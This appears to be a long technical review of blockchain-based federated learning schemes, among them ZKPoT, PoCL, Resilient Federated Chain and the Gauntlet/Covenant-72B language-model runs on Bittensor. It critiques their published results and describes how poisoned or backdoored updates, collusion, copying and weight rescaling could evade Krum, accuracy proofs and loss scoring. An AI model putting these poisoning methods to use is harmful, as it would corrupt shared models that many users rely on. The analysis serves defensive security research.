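Selection between pools did improve the loss. The loss on an example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.7, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore have very different losses if one is more confident in its mistakes. The table shows Krum's results on Fashion-MNIST under the label-flip attack, with selection by loss.

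| | Accuracy without pools | Accuracy with pools | Loss without pools | Loss with pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attackers | 86% | 88% | 1.70 | 0.62 |
| Attackers in one pool | 85% | 87% | 1.82 | 0.70 |
| Attackers in every pool | 84% | 88% | 1.69 | 0.57 |

García-Márquez and colleagues say that pools reduce overfitting, which is plausible. Krum selects one client's model, which has just been trained for ten passes over about 300 images and can easily become overconfident. Each pool supplies one such model, and the selection step picks the least overconfident. When the researchers selected by accuracy instead, pools lowered the loss slightly more in the first two scenarios, but only from 1.91 to 1.49 when every pool contained attackers.

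But the improvement is just as large when nobody attacks. It comes from comparing several models on held-out data, which a single server could also do by testing the few updates with the best Krum scores. The improvement also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with attackers in every pool, Krum's loss was 0.56 without pools and 0.55 with them.

### Whether the backdoors failed

In the backdoor attack, malicious clients put a white box in the bottom right corner of their images and gave those images a label of their choice. García-Márquez and colleagues also measured accuracy and loss on this second task, where high accuracy should mean that the attack worked. Backdoor accuracy ended between 56% and 80% with Krum, Bulyan or GeoMed, with or without pools.

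They nevertheless count these attacks as failures because the backdoor loss was very high. In one EMNIST run using GeoMed with pools, with attackers in one pool, the backdoor accuracy was 77% but the loss was 20.16, compared with 0.60 on ordinary images. They attribute the high loss to the model's low confidence when it gives the attacker's label, and say a confidence threshold could filter out such predictions.

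This explanation cannot be right. With ten classes, the most likely class has a probability of at least 10%, so the loss on a correct prediction is at most $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. If 77% of the images have a loss of 2.3 or less, the other 23% must have an average loss of about 80 to bring the overall average to 20.16. The model is therefore almost certain that those images do not belong to the attacker's class, and a confidence threshold would not change that.

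A better test is to compare the backdoor accuracy with that of an unattacked model. If every test image carries the white box, an unattacked model should give the attacker's label to about 10% of them, the ones that belong to that class anyway. The KFC results fit this estimate. García-Márquez and colleagues measured backdoor accuracies of about 7–12% where the backdoor failed and 97–100% for undefended models. The RFC paper reports no score for an unattacked model, and most of its backdoor accuracies are not close to either range.

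They would make sense if only some of the test images had the white box and the others had their normal labels. Let $q$ be the share with the box and $A$ the model's ordinary accuracy. The backdoor accuracy should then be about $(1-q)A + 0.1q$ if the backdoor failed and $(1-q)A + q$ if it worked. The table applies these formulas with $q = 30\%$ for CIFAR-10 and $q = 20\%$ for EMNIST, values chosen to fit the results.

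| | Ordinary accuracy | Expected if the backdoor failed | Expected if it worked | Reported backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PoFL, attackers in one pool | 96% | 70% | 97% | 70–71% |
| CIFAR-10, PoFL, attackers in every pool | 82–86% | 60–63% | 87–90% | 87–88% |
| CIFAR-10, Krum without pools | 78–80% | 58–59% | 85–86% | 56–60% |
| EMNIST, PoFL, attackers in every pool | 98% | 80% | 98% | 98% |
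| EMNIST, Krum with pools, attackers in every pool | 97% | 80% | 98% | 78% |

The close match suggests that García-Márquez and colleagues are right that Krum stopped the backdoor, though for a different reason from the one they give. Testing an unattacked model on the same images would settle this. Krum also stopped the backdoor without pools, so the pools again made no visible difference. On Celeba-S, the backdoor accuracy of undefended FedAvg was 77–80%, about the same as for the defended models, so only the loss distinguishes them.

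PoFL also resisted attackers in one pool less completely than its final score suggests. In the CIFAR-10 run with selection by loss, backdoor accuracy ended at 70% but reached 94% during training, with a backdoor loss of only 0.27. A backdoored candidate had evidently won a round before later rounds removed its effect. Anyone who downloaded the global model at that point would have received the backdoor.

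García-Márquez and colleagues suggest that a backdoored candidate usually loses because learning a second task makes it slightly worse at the ordinary task. If an attacker avoided this drop in accuracy, the backdoored candidate would win a third of the time against two equally good honest ones, and its chance of losing ten rounds in a row would be under 2%.

Krum also faced an easy version of the attack. The threat model lets attackers know the aggregation rule and enlarge their updates by model replacement. Enlarged updates lie far from the honest ones, so Krum rejects them. An attacker who knows that the system uses Krum would keep the update close to the others, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did when they found that Krum strengthened their attack. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks on federated learning, criticises inconsistent test settings and unrealistic threat models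 across the field. It also reports that bugs in the official code of several attacks make them look more successful than they are.

### Malicious miners and a public validation set

García-Márquez and colleagues argue that RFC's security depends on the diversity of the pools "rather than an assumption of server integrity", but the attackers they consider control only clients. They call a miner compromised when its pool contains a malicious client, even though the miner itself still combines the updates honestly.

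A malicious miner could ignore its clients and submit any model it liked. Krum would not prevent this, because the miner runs it. Other nodes could catch the miner by repeating the calculation, but they would need all the updates from its pool, and RFC's selection step uses only the finished candidates. The accuracy test would still reject a model ruined by flipped labels, but not one with a well-made backdoor.

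The public validation set makes this easier. In every round, a malicious miner could train a backdoored model on the validation images until the model classified nearly all of them correctly and beat honest candidates that score 96%. If the pools use plain averaging, a single malicious client could do the same by model replacement. Qu and colleagues tried to prevent such cheating by encrypting the test data, and Wang and colleagues by releasing it only after the pools had committed to their models, but RFC does neither.

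Whoever supplies the validation set must also be honest. Suppose 2% of its images carry the attacker's trigger and the attacker's label. A backdoored model would then score up to two percentage points higher than an honest model that is equally accurate on the other images. The accuracy test would favour the backdoored model, and honest nodes that repeated the test would get the same result.

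## ZKPoT and PoCL: testing accuracy without handing over the model

In Resilient Federated Chain, every pool can see the validation images, and the nodes that select a winner can see every candidate model. This is risky because a client that knows the test set can train on it, and a validator that receives a client's model can use it to learn about the client's private data. Two other designs measure a model's accuracy without giving the model to the validators. Zero-Knowledge Proof of Training (ZKPoT) uses cryptographic proofs, and in Proof-of-Collaborative-Learning (PoCL), participants send one another predictions.

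### What models and test sets give away

*Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers two attacks that a malicious validator could make on a client's model. In membership inference, the validator works out whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in the training data. In model inversion, it tries to reconstruct the training data. The usual defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training, but the noise makes the model less accurate.

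Taherpour and Wang (2026), in *ZK-HybridFL*, argue that changes in a client's score on a public test set from round to round may reveal something about the client's training data. They also object that a fixed test set covers only a limited variety of data.

A client can exploit a public test set even without training on it. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 90%, tests them on 1,000 public images and submits the highest scorer. Each measured accuracy varies by about one percentage point by chance. If the versions make independent errors, the highest score will overstate the model's true accuracy by nearly two points on average.

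The remedy is to choose or release the test data only after clients have fixed their models, as in the later version of Proof of Federated Learning. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a method for auditing language models, the auditor likewise chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to a model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the statement might be "the model I have committed to labels 820 of these 1,000 images correctly", and the secret is the model's parameters. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) lists three requirements:

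- Completeness: an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement.
- Soundness: a dishonest prover has almost no chance of convincing anyone of a false one.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

*zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) developed such proofs for the predictions and accuracy of convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. *FedChain* (Wang, 2023) proposed that competing pools prove their models' accuracy this way, but did not measure how long the proofs took. In zkCNN, the prover and verifier exchange several messages, which is inconvenient when hundreds of nodes check the same claim. ZKPoT instead uses a zk-SNARK, a short proof in a single message that anyone can check.

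*ZENO* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains how to turn a neural network's calculation into a zk-SNARK. Software first breaks the calculation into additions and multiplications. It then writes equations, called constraints, that the inputs and intermediate results must satisfy, and compresses them into a small proof, using random numbers to hide the secret values.

Some operations need many more constraints than others. Adding numbers or multiplying a secret number by a public one needs no constraint of its own, but each product of two secret numbers needs one. In ZKPoT the test images are public and the parameters are secret, so the multiplications in the first layer add no constraints. In later layers, the parameters and the values they multiply are both secret, so each multiplication adds a constraint. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, also needs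 many constraints, because the proof system cannot compare two numbers directly and has to split each number into about 254 bits to find its sign.

### One round of ZKPoT

A task publisher starts the chain with an initial global model and keeps the test set back. It also runs a setup procedure that creates a proving key for the clients and a verification key for everyone. The keys work for one model architecture and remain valid as long as the architecture stays the same. Each round then has six steps:

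1. Clients download the global model and train it on their own data.
2. Each client quantises its model, which means converting the parameters to integers, because the proof system cannot handle fractions. An integer $q$ represents the number $S(q - Z)$, where $S$ is a scale and $Z$ an offset. With $S = 0.01$ and $Z = 128$, for example, a parameter of 0.374 becomes 165, which represents 0.37.
3. The client sends the publisher a commitment, which fixes the quantised model without revealing it, as in Biscotti. The commitment is $g^{w} h^{r}$, where $w$ stands for the parameters, $r$ is a random number that hides them, and $g$ and $h$ are public.
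4. The publisher sends the client the test images and labels. The client runs its quantised model on them and generates a proof of its accuracy.
5. The client submits a transaction containing its claimed accuracy, the commitment and the addresses where it has stored the proof and the model. As in Proof of Federated Learning, the other participants check the claims from the highest accuracy down. The first client whose proof two thirds of all clients accept becomes the leader.
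6. The leader checks the remaining proofs, excludes models below an accuracy threshold, averages the others with FedAvg and publishes the new global model in a block.

In BFLC and VBFL, honest validators can measure different accuracies for the same update because they test it on their own private data. ZKPoT solves this problem because honest nodes that check the same proof all get the same answer, so they can vote on it without reconciling conflicting scores.

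### What the proofs cost

Fu and colleagues simulated 100 clients on a single laptop, with 20 training in each round. The CIFAR-10 classifier was a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network, and its layer sizes imply about 75,000 parameters. The MNIST classifier had two layers and about 102,000 parameters. The table gives the average time in seconds for each stage.

| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
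| Setup (once) | 204.5 | 193.3 |
| Commitment | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Generating a proof | 195.4 | 168.1 |
| Verification | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Creating the block | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The number of clients has little effect on proving and verification times. With 200 clients, generating a CIFAR-10 proof took 198 seconds and verification took 6.8 seconds. At that rate, these two stages alone would take about 11 hours over the 200 rounds of the CIFAR-10 experiment.

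The proofs are small. ZKPoT uses a proof system called Groth16, whose proofs always consist of three elements of a mathematical group, according to the security firm zkSecurity. Fu and colleagues don't report a proof size, but *zkSNARks with short proof sizes* gives 1,536 bits (192 bytes) for the elliptic curve they used.

Fu and colleagues also don't say how many test images a proof covers, and the number may be small. Feng and colleagues report that proving LeNet's output for one image takes hundreds of seconds with Arkworks, the software family that provides ZKPoT's curve implementation. ZKPoT's optimisations reduce this work, but its 195 seconds may still cover only a few images. Accuracy measured on ten images can only be a multiple of 10%, so the ranking of clients would depend largely on luck.

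Faster proof systems could help. *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Qu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proves inference by VGG-16, a much larger image classifier, in 12.6 seconds, 6.7 times faster than zkCNN. At that rate, separate proofs for 1,000 images would still take three and a half hours.

Liang and colleagues estimate 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They calculated these figures for a 512-token text by adding up times measured for individual operations. The proofs for the smaller models are about 17 to 20 MiB each, roughly 100,000 times the size of a Groth16 proof.

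### ZKPoT's accuracy and privacy tests

Without attackers, ZKPoT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was just over 50%. The baselines were models trained with differential privacy at three noise levels. The baseline with the least noise came close to ZKPoT's accuracy but fluctuated more, and the other two did worse.

The comparison with adding noise favours ZKPoT because the two methods protect against different people. Noise in a model protects the client's data from everyone who receives the model, including the leader, whereas ZKPoT's leader receives the models without noise. In the privacy tests, attackers who could not see a ZKPoT model did little better than guessing, but this follows almost directly from their not having the model.

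It is also unclear whether ZKPoT hides the models from other clients. Each transaction contains the model's address on IPFS, a file-sharing network that finds files by their hashes. Anyone with the address can normally download the file, and Fu and colleagues do not describe encryption or any other restriction on access.

In the security test, one third of the clients were malicious. They claimed a higher accuracy than their models had, and any that became leader would replace the global model with random numbers. The global model's accuracy was unaffected because they could not prove their claims. This is good evidence that the proofs stop clients from lying about accuracy, but Fu and colleagues did not test label flips or backdoors, or compare ZKPoT with a median or Krum.

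An attacker can also become leader by training a good model. If a third of the clients are malicious but train as well as the others, one of them will lead in about a third of the rounds. That client can then publish random numbers as the global model, because no other node in ZKPoT checks the average. *ZkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues) addresses this threat by requiring the aggregator to prove that it combined the clients' updates correctly. ZKPoT would need a similar proof from its leader.

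### What a proof of accuracy leaves open

Clients have to trust the publisher with both the proof setup and the test set. The setup uses secret numbers, and anyone who keeps them can forge proofs, so a dishonest publisher could "prove" any accuracy for an accomplice's model. Many systems reduce this risk by having several parties run the setup together, so no one learns all the secrets. ZK-HybridFL leaves the setup to a committee. But sharing the setup wouldn't stop a publisher from choosing a biased test set or sending it to an accomplice early.

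The test set can leak even if the publisher is honest, because ZKPoT sends it to each client as soon as that client commits. A client that commits early can pass it to an accomplice that is still training. The publisher could prevent this by waiting until all clients have committed before sending the test set. Every round would also need new test data, as in the later version of Proof of Federated Learning, because verifiers need the images and labels to check the proofs. Fu and colleagues do not say whether the test set changes between rounds.

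Zero-Knowledge Proof of Training proves only how many correct predictions the committed model makes, not that the client did any training. A client could download the global model, commit to it unchanged and prove its accuracy. In VBFL's tests, a model's accuracy fell sharply during local training, so an untrained copy might beat the honest clients' models and make its sender the leader.

Proving the training itself takes far more computation. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a system that needs 882 seconds to prove one training step for a network with 10 million parameters. A client that makes five passes over 500 images in batches of 50 takes 50 steps, which would need about 12 hours of proving per round at that rate. A proof of training also wouldn't stop every attack, because a client that flips labels or adds triggers to its images can still follow the training procedure exactly and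 prove that it did.

A backdoored model with high ordinary accuracy passes ZKPoT's test, as it does the tests in BFLC and Resilient Federated Chain. If the system hides models as intended, only the leader could check for unusual updates with a filter such as Krum. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificates cover only one stated property and do not guarantee a model's safety or origin more broadly.

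The leader also needs to confirm that the uploaded model is the one the client committed to. The proof applies to the committed model, but the leader averages the file at the address in the transaction, so a client could prove the accuracy of a good model and upload a different one. The leader could detect this by asking the client to reveal $r$ and recomputing the commitment, or by running the uploaded model on the test images. Fu and colleagues describe neither check.

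In ZK-HybridFL, each client proves its model's loss on a private batch of its own data, so no shared test set is needed. The proof shows that the client calculated the loss correctly, but the client still chooses the data. An attacker who has trained a model to classify cats as dogs can commit to a test batch of cats labelled as dogs and prove a low loss. The client commits to the model and the test batch together, after training, so it could also have trained on the test batch. Taherpour and Wang acknowledge that the basic proof does not stop clients from submitting trivially small or effectively unchanged updates, and they add further defences against these.

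### How PoCL ranks predictions

In *Proof-of-Collaborative-Learning*, Sokhankhosh and Rouhani (2024) call PoCL's participants miners because they add transactions to a blockchain, but the miners also train the model as clients do. PoCL builds on Proof of Federated Learning, in which one pool wins and does not share its model with the others. In PoCL, all miners train the same global model, and several can win a round.

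An administrator sets the deadlines, and each round proceeds as follows:

1. Each miner trains the global model. Before the first deadline, it publishes a hash of its trained model and some test records without their labels.
2. The miners receive one another's records and send predictions to a smart contract. The second deadline allows just enough time to run the model once.
3. Each miner knows the labels of its own records, so it can calculate the loss of everyone's predictions on them. It ranks the other miners by loss, with ties going to whoever answered first, and submits the ranking as its vote.
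4. The smart contract selects the $K$ miners with the most votes. They send their models to an aggregator, which compares the models with the published hashes and combines them with FedAvg.
5. The smart contract puts the winners' transactions in the next block and pays them.

Only the winners reveal their models, and only to the aggregator, but everyone sees the test records. PoCL therefore uses only public training data, which makes it unsuitable for hospitals that want to keep their scans private.

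Sokhankhosh and Rouhani tested PoCL on CIFAR-10 for 20 rounds with ten miners and five winners per round. Five miners had four times as much data as the other five. The miners with more data tended to win the early rounds and earned more overall, although the others won more rounds in total.

In a second experiment, two malicious miners set all their models' parameters to zero and made their predictions with nearest neighbours, a simple method that gives each image the label of the most similar training images. They also reversed their votes, but neither won a round.

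### Copying, collusion and biased test records

Nearest neighbours is a weak classifier for photographs, so these attackers had little chance. A more capable attacker could train a good model and a poisoned one, use the good one to make its predictions, and publish the hash of the poisoned one. The hash shows the attacker did not change the poisoned model later, but doesn't link that model to the predictions. The aggregator could catch this by running each winning model on the test records, but PoCL does not include this step.

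An attacker may not need a model. If the test records come from the same public datasets as the training data, the attacker can store those datasets in advance and look up each image's correct label. This is faster than running the model, so the deadline does not prevent the attack.

Miners could also copy predictions. If the smart contract's data are visible before the deadline, a miner can wait for the others to submit and then submit the average of their predictions, which is often better than any single model's. Breaking ties by submission time would not prevent this, because the average would rarely tie with another submission. A standard solution is for miners to submit hashes of their predictions first and reveal the predictions after the deadline.

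Collusion is harder to prevent because only the owner of a test record knows its label. A miner can share its labels with accomplices or rank those accomplices first regardless of their predictions, and nobody else can check the ranking. Suppose each ranking gives ten points to the best miner and one to the worst, and four of the ten miners collude by ranking one another highest. If the honest miners rank the colluders about average, each colluder gets about 67 points and each honest miner about 47. The colluders would probably take four of the five winning places.

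If the honest miners ranked the two attackers in the experiment last, each attacker would have had 31 points under the same scoring rule, against 61 for the average honest miner. Reversing two votes out of ten therefore could not have changed the outcome.

Requiring miners to commit to their labels and reveal them after the vote would expose false rankings, but not badly chosen test records. An attacker can submit images that carry a backdoor trigger and commit to the backdoor's label as the correct one. An accomplice's backdoored model would then rank first on those records. Honest test records can also be biased. PoCL counts every miner's ranking as a vote, including a children's hospital's, but nine general hospitals could outvote it.

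### Accurate models that average badly

PoCL and ZKPoT both test models one at a time and then average them. Averaging can fail even if every model is accurate. Consider a neuron with an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.4, separated by a ReLU. For an input of 1, it passes on 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. An attacker can multiply the first weight by ten and divide the second by ten without changing the output:

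| | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight | Output for an input of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four honest winners | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| The attacker | 5.0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Average of all five | 1.4 | 0.328 | 0.46 |

If the attacker does this throughout an honest model, its predictions and accuracy stay the same, but averaging it with the other models can damage the global model. Neither better test data nor a zero-knowledge proof of accuracy would reveal the attack. Krum would probably reject the altered model because its parameters are far from everyone else's.

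PoCL's payments would even reward this attack. A winner's reward is

$$R_i = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{n=1}^{N_l} \left| W_n^l - \tilde{W}_n^l \right|$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $N_l$ the number of parameters in layer $l$, and $W$ and $\tilde{W}$ are the winner's and the global model's parameters. Sokhankhosh and Rouhani intend this to measure how much each winner contributed, but it measures only how far the winner's parameters are from the global model's. In the example, the attacker would earn four times as much as an honest winner if the smart contract compared their parameters with the new average.

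### Proof of Reasoning

*Proof of Reasoning for Privacy Enhanced Federated Blockchain Learning at the Edge* describes a method that hides the test data and publishes the model. Each participant first trains an encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, and then a small classifier that works on the encoded images. The encoder sees only part of each image, so others should not be able to reconstruct the original. The participant then adds the classifier's parameters to a block, along with at least one encoded image, the classifier's output for it and the correct label.

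Other nodes can run the classifier on the encoded image and check that the output matches within a set tolerance. They then run every classifier on all the encoded images and rank the results. One suggested rule for ten classes gives a classifier ten points if it ranks the correct class first, nine if second, and so on.

These checks confirm that the reported output came from the published classifier. Since nobody else sees the original image, they cannot confirm that the label is right or that the encoded values came from a real image. The paper acknowledges that malicious models can pass the first check and relies on the ranking to limit their effect.

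The experiments had no malicious participants, so they did not test this. With CIFAR-10 divided among four participants, the classifiers reached 55% to 56% accuracy, compared with about 61% for a classifier trained on all the data. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, the classifiers of four participants reached 82% to 90%. If each of four participants contributes one encoded image, the ranking uses only four examples, and one false label affects a quarter of them.

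## Gauntlet on Bittensor: loss scoring in an open training network

Researchers tested nearly all the systems described so far on small models and controlled every participant. Gauntlet has run on a public network where nobody vets the clients or their hardware. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe using Gauntlet to train a language model on Bittensor, a blockchain where anyone can register, contribute updates and earn the network's currency, TAO.

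The clients pool computing power and all train on the same public collection of web text, so they have no private data to protect. Honest updates should therefore be fairly similar, and a validator can test each one on the kind of text the client trained on. The problem with the children's hospital, where a useful update scores badly on everyone else's data, should rarely arise.

### Scoring one update

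At the end of each round, clients have a short window in which to publish their updates. A validator then tests some of them by measuring how much each one improves the model:

$$\text{LossScore}_p(D) = L(w_t, D) - L(w_t - \beta \Delta_p, D)$$

Here $w_t$ is the current global model, $\Delta_p$ is client $p$'s update, $D$ is a random batch of training text, $L$ is the model's average loss on that text, and $\beta$ is the size of the test step. A positive score means the update lowered the loss. Lidin and colleagues made $\beta$ smaller than the normal learning rate because one client's update is noisier than an average of many, and a full step could make a useful update look harmful.

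The scores vary widely from round to round, even for a client that always trains in the same way. Within a single round, however, clients that had trained on more text usually ranked higher. The validator therefore treats each round as a match between the clients it has tested. It feeds the results into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, which gives each client a lasting rating even if the validator tests it only occasionally.

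Ratings alone would not stop copying. Clients can read one another's updates, so a lazy client could republish somebody else's before the window closes, or register several times and submit the same update under each name. The copy would get as good a LossScore as the original. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each client its own portion of text in every round. The validator calculates one LossScore on the assigned text and another on random text, and updates a running average:

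$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma \mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{assigned}}) - \text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{random}})\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how slowly the average changes. Training on a text usually improves the model more on that text than on others, so an honest client's $\mu$ becomes positive. A copied update comes from training on another client's text, so it does better on the copier's assigned text only about half the time, and the copier's $\mu$ stays near zero. The client's final score is $\mu$ multiplied by its rating.

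Suppose the current model has a loss of 3.000 on a random batch, and a small step along client A's update lowers it to 2.996. A's LossScore on that batch is 0.004. On the text assigned to A, the loss falls from 3.020 to 3.014, for a score of 0.006. The score is higher on the assigned text, so the sign is +1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and A's average was 0.78, the new average is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.80. Multiplying this by A's rating of 24 gives a final score of 19.2. The table compares A with three other invented clients.

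| | LossScore on random text | LossScore on assigned text | $\mu$ | Rating | Final score | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trains as instructed | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.80 | 24 | 19.2 | 39% |
| B trains on twice as much text | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.80 | 30 | 24.0 | 61% |
| C copies B's update | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| D sends noise | −0.020 | −0.020 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Each client's pay is proportional to the square of the gap between its score and the lowest score. A client whose gap is 25% larger than another's therefore earns about 56% more. Lidin and colleagues chose the square so that someone with ten GPUs would run one strong client instead of ten weak ones.

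The comparison ignores how far apart the two LossScores are, so Client C might do better by adding a little training on its own assigned text to the copied update. Lidin and colleagues did not report a test of copying.

### Fast checks and the choice of contributors

Loss tests take a lot of computation, so the validator also runs lighter checks on a larger group of clients. A client fails if it publishes nothing, misses the submission window or uses the wrong format. Each client must also send two values from each block of parameters in its copy of the model. The validator compares these with its own copy to estimate how many steps apart the two are, and fails the client if the gap is more than about three steps.

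Each failure multiplies $\mu$ by 0.75. Three failures in a row would reduce client A's 0.80 to 0.34, and it could quickly lose its place. The validator always includes the current contributors in these checks.

Only the clients with the highest final scores contribute to the model. In the first run, the top 15 each had a weight of one fifteenth. Clients just below the cut-off keep training and can replace any contributor that drops out.

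### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

Lidin and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds. In each round, validators scored five clients and the system combined 15 updates. The standard training script processed about 400,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per client per round, though clients could change it to process more.

The baseline model was trained conventionally with AdamW, a standard optimiser, using 15 workers that each processed 400,000 tokens per step. The table gives accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

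| | Tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet run | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0% | 71.4% | 59.2% |
| AdamW baseline | 120 billion | 51.0% | 71.9% | 58.9% |

The two models are about equally good. In the first half of training, the Gauntlet model's loss fell faster than the baseline's, which Lidin and colleagues take as a sign that the payments encouraged clients to process more text or tune their settings. Extra text would also make the comparison less clear, because both models had the same number of training steps, but if the clients processed 200 billion tokens, the Gauntlet model needed two thirds more text than the baseline to reach a similar result.

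### Covenant-72B

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report a later, much larger run that trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could still join without approval, but each client needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which few people own.

Each client trained for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, and then sent a compressed update. From every 4,096 parameters, it sent only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits, a 146-fold reduction from the 131,072 needed to send every change at full precision. The client stored most of what it had left out and added it to its next update.

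Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging updates took 70 seconds per round on average, with uploads limited to 110 megabits per second. But their compression figures imply an update of about 2 GB, which would take more than two minutes to upload at that speed, so the limit may apply to each GPU rather than each client.

The table compares the model with two models that single organisations trained in data centres, K2 from LLM360 and LLaMA-2-70B from Meta. It also includes INTELLECT-1, which vetted participants trained over the internet.

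| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | 32.7% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8% | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8% | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| PIQA | 77.4% | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8% | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |
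| HellaSwag | 70.3% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande | 63.3% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

Covenant-72B trained on just over half as much text as LLaMA-2-70B. It beat LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU and ARC-Easy and lost on the other five tests. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so the scores don't isolate the effect of open participation. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that users would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024. The run is good evidence that paid strangers can train a large model together, though this model is not close to the best of 2026.

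### What the runs reveal about attacks

Neither run measured a deliberate attack. In the 2025 paper, Lidin and colleagues simulated three clients, none of which tried to damage the model. One trained normally, one processed twice as much text, and one paused for three rounds and then continued from an outdated model. The rating quickly placed the client that processed more text at the top and the outdated one at the bottom. These results show that Gauntlet can reward extra work and detect a common fault.

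Covenant-72B's training had an average of 24.4 active clients per round, and 16.9 of them contributed to the model. The limit was 20 contributors, so the validator often excluded updates while places were still free. Lidin and colleagues mention failed checks, poor quality and suspected copying as reasons but do not count them separately. It is therefore unclear whether any excluded clients were malicious, since slow connections or faulty software could explain all the exclusions.

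In the 2025 paper, Lidin and colleagues concede that Gauntlet may fail to detect some attacks, and that one bad update can get through before the client's score falls. If the validator that chooses the contributors tests five clients, at least ten of the 15 updates in a round enter the model without a loss test. If it picked those five at random from 25 active clients, a contributor would escape testing in four rounds out of five. An attacker could train honestly until it reached the top 15 and then send a harmful update.

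Their example is an update so large that it overwhelms the others. The loss test in the first run could not have detected such an update even if the validator had tested that client. The validator kept only the sign of each value before taking the test step, and multiplying an update by 1,000 changes none of the signs. The enlarged update would therefore get the same LossScore as the original, although Lidin and colleagues write that badly scaled updates often score poorly.

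Normalisation, a simple form of robust aggregation, protected against oversized updates. The first run rescaled all updates to the same length before averaging them, and Covenant-72B scaled them relative to their median length. Lidin and colleagues write that normalisation greatly reduced the influence of Byzantine clients in practice, but they give no measurements.

A backdoor would be harder to stop. A client could train on its assigned text and on examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour. Its update would still lower the loss on ordinary text, and especially on the assigned text, so both its rating and its $\mu$ could stay high. Normalisation would prevent the client from replacing the model in one round, but the client could contribute a fifteenth of every update for thousands of rounds.

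*SENTINEL* (2026) tested deliberate attacks on decentralised language-model training in more than 75 set-ups. Unlike in Gauntlet, each machine holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next machine, so attackers can tamper with those intermediate results as well as with gradients. The attacks aimed to disrupt training. We can't tell from them how Gauntlet would cope with a client that submits a whole, well-made malicious update.

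### What the blockchain does

Fortune (2025) reported that Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded Bittensor in 2019 and that its currency was worth $2.7 billion. The network consists of subnets, each with its own task and scoring rules. Gauntlet ran on subnet 3, called Templar. Bittensor calls the clients miners, though in Gauntlet they train a model and do not propose blocks.

Bittensor's consensus rule for scores, Yuma consensus, does not decide which updates enter the model. It decides how much each client earns. Every validator posts a weight for each client, and the chain combines these weights by stake. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, give the benchmark for client $j$ as

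$$\bar{W}_j = \max\Big\{ w : \sum_{i:\,W_{ij} \ge w} S_i \ge \kappa \Big\}$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from validator $i$, $S_i$ is that validator's share of the stake and $\kappa$ is normally one half. In words, the benchmark is the highest weight that validators with at least half the stake support. The chain cuts any higher weight down to the benchmark and then adds up the weights in proportion to stake. Each client's share of the total determines its pay.

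Suppose three validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a client weights of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.50. The second and third together hold 60% of the stake and both assign at least 0.12, so 0.12 is the benchmark. The chain reduces the third validator's weight to 0.12, and the client's combined weight is 0.112. If the third validator held 60% of the stake and the first and second held 25% and 15%, the benchmark would be 0.50 and the combined weight 0.343. According to Bittensor's documentation, the rule resists manipulation only when honest validators hold most of the stake.

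Validators also earn more when their weights agree with the consensus. This discourages false scores, but it gives a validator a reason to copy other validators' weights and skip the loss tests, which take a lot of compute.

The work in the first run was divided as follows:

| Task | Who or what performed it |
|---|---|
| Registering clients and publishing where to find their updates | Blockchain |
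| Providing a common clock for deadlines | Blockchain |
| Storing and delivering updates | Commercial cloud storage |
| Testing updates | Validators |
| Combining validators' scores and paying clients | Blockchain, through Yuma consensus |
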